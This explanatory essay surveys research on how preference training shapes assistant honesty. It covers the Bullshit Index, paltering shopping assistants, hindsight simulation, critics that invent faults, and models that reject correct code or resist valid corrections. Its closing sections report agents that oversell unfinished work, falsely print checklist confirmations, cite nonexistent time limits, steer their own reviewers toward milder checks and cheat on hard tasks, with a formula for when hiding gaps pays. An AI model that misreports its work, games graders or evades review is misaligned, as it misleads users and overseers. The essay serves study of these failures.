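Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean belief where the claim is yes − mean belief where the claim is no) / (standard deviation of beliefs) × √(q(1 − q))

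Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims, and q is the share of claims that are "yes". An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated. The table shows the calculation for an assistant asked about four products.

| Belief that the product has the feature | Honest claims | Low bar for yes | Unrelated claims | Reversed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
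| 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 0.1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Correlation, r | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column describes a systematic liar, who has to keep track of the truth to reverse it. This is why the index is low, and only the sign of r distinguishes lying from honesty.

In Marketplace, RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The change is clear, but the second column of claims shows that it need not mean indifference. An assistant that says yes unless it is nearly sure the feature is missing still follows its beliefs, but it needs less confidence to say yes. If it said yes about every product, the index would be undefined, because there would be no negative claims to average. After RLHF, about 83 per cent of Llama 3's claims in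 the three-version test were positive, so it was moving in that direction.

The index also works only if the model's beliefs vary. The results on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios that the group wrote for 100 kinds of assistant, are much weaker evidence than the Marketplace result. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had high scores of 0.952 and 0.987, but the calculation used only scenarios with a real drawback, such as an investment fund with high risks, and measured whether the assistant disclosed it. A model that believed and disclosed every drawback would have no defined index. The paper also prints a correlation of −0.48 beside GPT-4o-mini's score, which would make the index 0.52, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

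### Whether a first token shows belief

The probability of a single token is a convenient but contested measure of belief. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities were a very poor indicator of the answers. The probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were.

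Marketplace avoids some of this because its belief question demands a single digit, so the first token is the whole answer. "Yes" was always option 1, so a model that favours the first option would seem to believe that products have more features than they do, but a constant bias would hardly affect a correlation. The index also doesn't need calibrated probabilities, provided they are higher for products that have the feature. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) offers some support for this.

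*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) objects on more general grounds. Different stages of training and different uses call for different output distributions, so a token's probability need not be the model's estimate of how likely something is to be true. The paper recommends having the model state a probability as part of its answer. But an assistant trained to please shoppers could learn to inflate that figure too. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) instead uses linear probes to look for belief-like representations in a model's internal activations.

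A simpler problem is that the belief question allowed only yes or no, although the assistant's claim could also be "uncertain". When the table did not specify a feature, the model could not give the honest answer, so the probability records a forced guess. The evidence that the model still knew the truth is strongest when the table listed the feature as absent. In those cases, the belief question mostly tests whether the model can read its own table, which is a narrow ability but the one it needs to tell a shopper that a product is unsuitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

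### Misleading a shopper without a false statement

An assistant can also mislead without stating anything false. Liang and colleagues looked for four forms of misleading language:

- **Empty rhetoric** sounds persuasive but adds nothing. A shopper needed an OLED screen, and the trained assistant praised the deep blacks and vivid colours that two televisions of unspecified panel type could potentially deliver.
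- **Paltering** uses true statements to create a false impression, usually by leaving something out.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "likely to have HDR" for a television whose table entry is blank.
- **Unverified claims** are confident statements without evidence. The assistant told one shopper that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, though its table did not specify this for the cheapest.

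In the example of paltering, a shopper needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. A $302 model and a $363 model had one, and the table did not specify the filter type of a $268 model. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and said that its power cord meant the shopper would not have to worry about the battery. It did not mention that the $302 model had the required filter.

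OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as an LLM judge, labelled each reply for the four forms. In Marketplace, RLHF raised paltering by 57.8 per cent, unverified claims by 55.6, empty rhetoric by 39.8 and weasel words by 26.8 (apparently percentage points). The changes were much smaller outside Marketplace, about 8 to 10 on BullshitEval and 4 to 10 on political questions.

To estimate the harm, the researchers regressed the shopper's true utility on the four labels. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards; the latter is close to the difference between buying nothing and buying the wrong product. Unverified claims were associated with a loss of just over half a point both before and after. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect. These results are associations, and their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the labels.

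People found the labels hard to apply. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each combination of 30 BullshitEval replies and four forms. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Form | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge's agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% |
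| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% |

When people agree this little, the majority view among ten of them depends partly on luck, and the study counted a tie as a yes. The judge matched people perfectly when at least 80 per cent of them agreed, but those are the easy cases. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning first and accepted its verdict 89 to 96 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues note that the reasoning probably influenced their answers.

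The disagreement may arise partly because participants read only the conversation, without the assistant's private information, so they could hardly recognise an omission. For weasel words, the judge's instructions list "might" and "could" among the warning signs, but a well-calibrated assistant should use such words when its product table has a blank. The counts of false and unsupported assurances are firmer evidence than the four labels because they rest on a comparison with the product table.

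Another way to avoid arguing about labels is to measure what the shopper ends up believing. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen and the agent talks about "a responsive panel". The customer wrongly concludes that it does. Counting false statements gives the agent a deception score of zero, but comparing the customer's beliefs with the laptop's actual features gives 0.6, a high score that fits most annotators' judgement.

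Chat models also mislead this way when a prompt asks them to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional praise for them 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They attached caveats and warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and invented facts only 3 points more often. The prompt caused this behaviour, so the experiment isn't evidence about the effects of training on ratings. But a test for fabrications alone would have missed most of it.

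### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

The remedy proposed by Liang and colleagues is to delay the rating. They call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, and it replaces the real outcome, which would be slow and costly to collect, with a simulated one:

1. The assistant answers the shopper's questions.
2. The simulated shopper reasons about the conversation and buys one of the products or nothing.
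3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts outcomes, reveals what followed. With partial hindsight, the shopper learns whether the purchase met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the shopper gets the full information.
4. The rater compares two conversations together with their outcomes, and PPO or DPO training uses the choice as usual.

In the theory behind this, an immediate rating reflects the utility the shopper expects, given their beliefs about the products. The assistant's words shape those beliefs, so it can raise the rating by raising the shopper's expectations. Hindsight simulation instead calculates expected utility from a world model's predictions, and the conversation is not an input to that model. The predictions may still be wrong, but the assistant cannot steer them toward a particular error by what it says.

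With Llama 2 and PPO, partial hindsight raised average true utility from −0.71 to 0.18 and lowered satisfaction from 0.97 to 0.41. Utility still reached 0.12 when the world model was the small assistant model itself, which predicted outcomes less accurately.

The study used people mainly for testing. Two hundred participants shopped with Llama 3 8B trained by DPO, half using a version trained on immediate ratings and half using one trained on partial hindsight. They rated the assistant after choosing. Those who bought something rated it again after learning whether the product met their requirement, and could then keep or return the product.

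| Average result with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a developer who collects ratings at the end of a chat, as ChatGPT does with its thumbs-up button. People could not tell the two assistants apart at that point. Among those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, early satisfaction did not correlate significantly with what they gained from the purchase.

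The differences in the other rows are large, but the study had 200 people judge replies prepared in advance for only ten scenarios. They were also shopping for a requirement the researchers had assigned, and weren't spending their own money.

Some of the effect carried over to other tasks. On question answering in HaluEval, a test for made-up information, Llama 3 scored 57 per cent before training in the shop, 50 per cent after training on immediate ratings and 58 per cent after hindsight training. Hindsight training seems mainly to have avoided the loss here, since it raised the original score by only one point.

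### Where hindsight falls short

An assistant trained with partial hindsight can still mislead shoppers in subtler ways. Liang and colleagues describe a shopper who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the assistant said that only the $950 model did, and the shopper bought it. The shopper then found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain, although the purchase scored only 0.81. Detecting the error requires information about the products the shopper did not buy, which real customers seldom get.

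Time is a harder limit. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps of the future can misjudge the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. This means that the fraction γ^(N+1) of everything that could be at stake lies beyond the simulation. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the last, 50 steps leave out about 0.5 per cent. If each counts for only 1 per cent less, as it might for a choice of career or medical treatment, 50 steps leave out 60 per cent. The bound also assumes that the simulated steps are right. In the shop, a product table settles the outcome, but no table exists for advice about a marriage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need a more adaptive form of simulation.

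*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, discusses such a case, in which a user repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. No single reply looks bad, but over weeks the reassurance can delay an honest assessment. One proposed solution is to prefer whole conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity, which requires collecting outcomes over time. An easier one is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of the conversation. That would bring back some of the original weakness, because the assistant's replies could influence the prediction.

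No published study appears to have tested hindsight simulation with customers making real purchases. The version Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 still relies on three simulated settings (the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses) and on human evaluations.

The closest recent evidence is *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), which trained small Qwen3 models each night on the day's work, using simulated users' reactions to decide which attempts to imitate. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the user knew whether the purchase was right, but on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the customer saw only the conversation and not the database the agent was supposed to change. A separate model classified the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked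 the agent.

Users' reactions were still unsafe to learn from when the users knew the outcome. On WebShop, one version of the reaction reader classified polite resignation as approval, and three of five training runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five runs stayed close to those trained on the true outcome for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of a model that judged its own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few clear verdicts to learn from.

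These users were language models, like the raters in Marketplace. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for people in evaluations of AI agents. Real customers might complain sooner than simulated ones, or never discover that a cheaper dishwasher had the same racks.

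## Critics that are rewarded for finding faults

Hindsight helps a rater only if the outcome eventually shows whether an answer was good. A developer can instead give the rater a critic, a second model that points out mistakes in the answer. But if developers also train the critic on ratings, it can earn good ratings by inventing faults, because a rater who could not find the mistakes alone may also be unable to tell a real objection from an invented one.

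The best-documented early case is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes its training and its mistakes.

### Planting bugs to create an answer key

The researchers needed code with known errors so they could tell which criticisms were right. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. In one example, a function that should create n separate lists instead creates n references to a single list, so a change to one appears in all of them. Contractors also had to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

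The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a small, unhelpful complaint) or a fake problem, and how concise and how good overall it was. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trained the critic to score highly on that model.

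The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and agreed more when they had one. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But knowing about one bug does not help a contractor decide whether the critic's other complaints are real.

### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

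The human reviewers were contractors who worked on ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. The paper gives the catch rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80 per cent of the time.

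The lead was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and a contractor had already caught, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critique 62.8 per cent of the time. People had an advantage on these bugs, since a person had found every one. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes did not know the programming library involved.

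CriticGPT also flagged things that were not wrong. One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It then criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write", although the task did not require writing to files.

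Nitpicks and invented bugs were much more common in CriticGPT's critiques than in human ones, but less common than in ChatGPT's. Preference training seems to have reduced these faults in this case. This makes sense because contractors had to answer questions about nitpicks and fake problems on the rating form and were instructed to favour accurate and concise critiques, so false alarms counted against a critique whenever a contractor noticed them.

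### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to identify the planted bug, but also more likely to include false claims. On code with naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning alone made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more bugs.

McAleese and colleagues used a search method to adjust this balance without retraining. It forces the critic to quote and comment on parts of the code, produces 28 samples for each program, and keeps the one with the highest value of

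reward model score + m × number of passages criticised

where m sets how much each extra criticism is worth. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 with two criticisms and another scores 0.7 with five. At m = 0.05 the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95, and at m = 0.2 the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. The standard version of CriticGPT used a middle setting that gave four criticisms on average. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant a separate round of data collection and training for each.

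Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred them to unaided human critiques 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for CriticGPT's own critiques, so the contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms.

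Two further tests measured whether critiques improve people's judgements. In the more encouraging one, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. In 24 per cent of the cases where it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may come from people believing false objections, since OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about invented bugs.

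In the other test, the right answer was known. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, only one of which had passed the official tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly.

### Why always objecting can pay

CriticGPT's raters could mark it down for false alarms. Suppose instead that nobody penalizes false alarms, and two critics review 100 programs, 20 of which contain a bug. The selective critic objects to 18 programs and is right about 15. The other critic objects to every program with a list of common errors, and its lists happen to include 19 of the 20 bugs.

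| | Selective critic | Critic that always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 15 | 19 |
| Programs with only false objections | 3 | 81 |
| Score at 1 point per bug | 15 | 19 |
| Score with 0.25 deducted per false alarm | 14.25 | −1.25 |

If only found bugs count, training will favour the critic that always objects, although the user can't tell from its objections which programs are broken. Deducting more than about 0.05 points for false objections reverses that preference.

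The right deduction depends on what a false alarm costs. OpenAI's later code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe, aims for comments with a high value of

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the reported bug is real, S is what catching it saves, V is the cost of checking the report, and F is the further damage from a false alarm. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even probability, above which a doubtful bug is worth reporting:

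p = (V + F) / (S + F)

If a bug would waste an hour, checking a report takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the critic should report the bug when it is more than 37.5 per cent sure. If V and F are zero, the threshold is zero and every suspicion is worth reporting. By the same formula, a true objection can still be a nitpick, because a typo that would take up two minutes is not worth a 10-minute check even if the critic is certain. With S = 1 and V = 0, the threshold is the same as the one Kalai and colleagues derived for guessing on tests.

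Trębacz and colleagues accept that their code reviewer misses some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. Developers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments. The researchers allow the automatic checks used in training to be over-sensitive, but warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy them may become overly cautious.

### Ordinary assistants that object too much

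There is little evidence that preference training causes this fault in ordinary assistants. Several studies have measured the behaviour, but most changed a prompt or the model's activations rather than comparing models with and without training on human ratings.

Rejecting correct code is the best-measured example. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. Every task had a correct program and a buggy one. The table shows how often each model rejected the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short tasks.

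| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when they were also asked for an explanation and a fix, even though they had to give these only if they rejected the program. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o accepted four fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. The longer prompt is therefore better only if a missed bug is at least 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

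Few of the objections were about style or speed. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2 per cent were about supposed logic errors and 14.1 per cent were based on a requirement that was not in the description. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), reduced the problem by not asking the model for a fix and having it list the actual requirements before it checked the code.

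### Training against agreement

Training a model to resist sycophancy could teach it to resist users even when they are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then offered the right answer and added "I am not sure". Three small models fine-tuned on examples of disagreement with mistaken users accepted the correction 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of the time. The same kinds of model accepted it 60.9 to 75.2 per cent of the time when they were only prompted to reason step by step.

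The test is somewhat unfair, because the user gave no reason and a hesitant guess looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how often a model gave up a right answer when a user merely doubted it and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given a note with real evidence. They then used DPO to train four models on comparisons that favoured keeping right answers under pressure.

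The worst result came from Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset. It gave up right answers 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 53.7 points less often when it received the evidence as a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the evidence. The three models in which the training worked as intended became less responsive to evidence in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset, though one decline was only 1.2 points. The training made the fourth model, Qwen3, yield more often.

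This is the closest evidence that preference training can make an assistant too stubborn, but the researchers built the comparisons themselves instead of having human raters choose them. The training data also covered only half of the skill, leaving out comparisons that rewarded updating on evidence. When Ma and colleagues added these, the same Llama model still gave in 26.4 points less often on that dataset and no longer became less responsive to evidence. But the two abilities failed to improve together in 7 of 16 combinations. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses similarly balanced data, pairing each question about a user's wrong belief with one where the user is right, so that the model does not learn to always disagree.

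Methods that don't change a model's weights have similar side effects. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) altered Llama 3 8B's activations to discourage agreement, and the model became 20 per cent less likely to agree with established facts, such as that the Earth is round. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that adopt fewer of users' unsupported claims also tend to adopt useful information less often, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models.

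Insufficient correction remains a problem alongside excessive correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that language models' responses to users' factual errors are ambiguous and ineffective.

### Caveats and self-corrections that change nothing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether preference training makes assistants list more trivial caveats. Results on reward models give evidence both for and against this, since many of these models score longer answers higher but hedged answers lower.

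There are better measurements of the self-correction that models display. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the passages in which eight reasoning models reconsider an answer they have already reached. It found that over 90 per cent of these passages confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. The models also reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ checked an answer, they mostly repeated their earlier reasoning.

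A check that confirms a right answer may still be genuine, just as a code review may be genuine when it finds no bugs. The small number of checks that corrected a wrong answer is a stronger sign of a problem. Human raters are also an unlikely cause, because developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. That reward doesn't penalize pointless checks, so the habit could persist even if nobody prefers it.

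### Scoring a critique by its results

Since CriticGPT, several methods have rewarded critiques for the revisions they lead to, rather than for how good they look to raters. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another model uses the critique to revise a program, and the critic is rewarded if the revised program passes its tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) applies the idea to tasks without tests by comparing the revised answers and rewarding critiques that led to preferred ones, but this again relies on a judge that may favour showy answers.

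Under either method, a false alarm reduces the critic's reward only if it makes the answer worse. If the reviser ignores bad advice, the critic can keep giving it. *RefCritic* (2025) therefore also rewards a correct verdict on the original answer, and *Critique-RL* (2025) trains for correct verdicts and better revisions in separate stages. With a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, two rounds of *Critique-RL* raised the critic's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones from 66.5 per cent after imitation training alone to 85.0 per cent. The accuracy of the revised answers rose from 44.2 to 49.5 per cent.

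A critic can reach the correct verdict while citing an invented fault. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching experts' grades. If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could earn full reward by giving that grade and citing a gap that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the cited faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy. The second model also supplied these quality scores, so the gain may partly reflect errors it missed.

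They used the same checks to train a model that writes a proof and then assesses it. The proof's grade counts for 76 per cent of the reward and the self-assessment for 24 per cent. A model that reports a fatal error in its worthless proof can earn 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect earns nothing. A model that writes a perfect proof but reports minor errors in it also loses reward, earning at most 0.88 instead of 1.

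*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares a verifier's objections with errors that experts have marked. It awards 1, 0.75 or 0.5 points depending on how well they match, and nothing for objecting to a correct proof. A verifier that always objects would score zero on every correct proof, but it could get 0.5 points on a flawed one for objections that poorly match the real error.

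## Agents that oversell unfinished work

A proof verifier can train on experts' grades, but much of the work people now give to AI agents has no answer key. An agent is a model that runs commands, edits files and checks results over many steps, sometimes for hours, and then reports what it did. The user often reads the report and checks only some of the work. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that these reports often make unfinished work look finished. The argument rests mainly on Greenblatt's own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

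### What the agents left out

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other things while it waits for a slow operation. The task also included letting users interrupt the program at certain points. The agent wrote a sensible plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The agent did not add the interruption points or run any new tests. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed.

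In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". That was true, but it made the main omission look like a design choice. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, the agent said it had not. When told to remove the old versions, it again did only part of the job and did not mention the rest.

According to Greenblatt, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left large, loosely specified tasks incomplete and then said it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts and those where a reader could not easily check whether the work was done. Its reports often contained a long list of completed steps, sometimes with tick marks, which gave little information but implied that nothing was missing. If a report had a section on limitations, it might mention an omission there without making clear that the agent had simply skipped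 something. The models almost never wrote that they were unsure whether they had done a good job.

In one of the simpler omissions, an agent setting up new computers ran a script, received error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when trying to use the machines.

Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but Greenblatt saw it cheat more. On some kinds of very hard task, it cheated well over half the time. For example, an agent building a software exploit may reasonably simulate some parts while it works on others, but agents sometimes presented a mostly simulated exploit as a full success. The comparison between the two models is uncertain because Greenblatt began giving agents harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out.

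### Reviewers who believed the write-up

An obvious safeguard is to have a second copy of the model review the work. This helped on straightforward tasks, especially when the reviewer had instructions not to trust existing descriptions. On harder tasks, a persuasive write-up could convince the reviewer too, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a milder review.

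AI reviewers' scores could also be a poor guide to progress. Runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better to reviewers, so a system that kept the highest-rated run would tend to keep those. Such a system would be doing best-of-N selection with the reviewer's score as the proxy reward.

Greenblatt tried several workarounds. One was a checklist that the agent had to complete before finishing, with a program that kept it running until it printed a sentence confirming that it had done so. The agent sometimes printed the sentence when it was false. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent might cite time constraints that did not exist. It worked better to split the task into smaller pieces and have a separate planning agent reassign whatever was missing. By Greenblatt's estimate, measures tailored to each problem resolved about 80 per cent of one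 aspect and about 50 per cent of a related one. But they made the work slower and more bloated, and with Opus 4.6 a very thorough checklist did more harm than good.

The false confirmations seem at odds with Greenblatt's observation that Anthropic's models had not lied in a direct and obviously intentional way. Part of the explanation may be that the agents also had to print the confirmation sentence in order to stop. Printing a required phrase is weaker evidence of deceit than volunteering a false statement, though both mislead the user.

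### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the general pattern apparent-success-seeking, a tendency across many kinds of task to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. It differs from sabotage, in which a model would deliberately do bad work to serve some other goal. Greenblatt saw no sign of such a goal.

Greenblatt suspects that this behavior comes from a jumble of habits that each scored well in training, such as listing achievements, avoiding tests that might fail and finding reasons to stop. A model that coherently pursued reward would instead work out what the grader would reward in each new situation and do that. The word "seeking" is therefore partly figurative.

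The models readily admit omissions when asked, which gives this view some support. An agent trying to appear successful would have good reason to say yes when a user asked whether it had followed all the instructions. However, training may separately have rewarded honest answers to direct questions, in which case a consistent reward-seeker would also admit the omission. The observations are not enough to determine which description is right, and both predict misleading reports when nobody asks.

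### Grading that rewards a tidy report

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, where the grader judges how the result looks. A small calculation shows how this could favour concealment. Suppose an agent has failed at one part of a task. The grader gives 1 for work that looks complete, g for a report that admits the gap, and c for a hidden gap that the grader discovers. If the grader discovers hidden gaps with probability d, hiding the gap earns 1 − d(1 − c) on average. Hiding therefore pays whenever

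d < (1 − g) / (1 − c)

If an admitted gap scores 0.6 and a discovered one 0.2, the grader has to catch at least half of the hidden gaps to remove the incentive to hide them. If both get the same mark, hiding a gap gives a higher expected score unless the grader catches every one. The formula may also explain why agents might skip a difficult part instead of trying it. A failed attempt is more likely to be discovered because it can leave an error message or a failing test, which skipped work does not.

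The grader in this account could be a person who compares reports, an LLM judge with a list of criteria, or a set of tests that covers only some of the requirements. Greenblatt's description of output that seems designed to convince "grader AIs or humans" covers more than one of these, and the report does not establish which Anthropic used. Only the first involves human preferences directly, so attributing the behaviour to RLHF proper is an inference. In each case, though, the underlying weakness would be the same, a grader that cannot distinguish good work from work that looks good.

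The mechanism has experimental support. In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model first learned to solve maths problems and later learned to satisfy an AI judge with wrong solutions. But nobody has published an experiment comparing the reports of two copies of an agent such as Opus 4.5, one trained with a careless grader and the other with a careful one.

### Other explanations

Limited ability must account for some of the bad work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on normaltech.ai, discusses two case studies from 2026 in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what was publishable and gradually drifted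 from their instructions. Such an agent could sincerely report success because it did not recognise the failure.

This does not explain why the agents could identify an omission as soon as somebody asked. In another of Greenblatt's examples, an agent built a set of questions that each required two steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to the first step. The agent presented a neat sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but named the flaw at once when asked whether it noticed any issues.

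Still, asking about problems also directs the model to look for them, and may suggest that the user already suspects something. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants wrongly admitted mistakes when a user merely sounded doubtful. Greenblatt noticed that a request to look for issues could similarly make the AI assume there was one, and on one occasion it kept asking where the problem was when there was none. The admissions in the cases Greenblatt describes were correct, but a proper test would ask the same question about finished work and count the false admissions.

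Context limits may explain some of the early stopping. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, and Opus 4.5 often finished just before its 200,000-token window was full. Training may have taught it to stop in time, particularly if older software handled a full window badly. A hard limit is a weaker explanation for Opus 4.6, which had a million-token window and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt considers it possible that a penalty for length, or for taking too long, has a similar effect. These pressures could explain why an agent stops early, but not why its report fails to mention the missing parts.

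Imitation could help overselling spread. Models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, and Greenblatt thinks that agents behave worse after reading misleading write-ups or earlier messages. This could explain why a second agent repeats the first one's exaggerations, but not why the first one exaggerated. It might have learned to do so from ordinary project reports, in which writers seldom dwell on what they skipped.

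Poor grading explains more of the pattern than any of the other explanations alone, because it accounts for both the skipped work and the flattering report. But the others probably contribute, and some of the evidence for poor grading is indirect. Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less than Anthropic's models did but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. Greenblatt speculates that Anthropic trained its models more on hard-to-grade tasks, which would make them both more useful on such tasks and more prone to overselling.

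### One user's experience and a forecast

The way Greenblatt used agents probably made these problems more frequent and easier to see. Greenblatt often gave them research or other hard-to-check tasks, and sometimes used a system in which a planning agent assigned work to many others for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less overselling. The report also draws on other people's impressions, but it contains no count of successes and failures over a defined set of tasks, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

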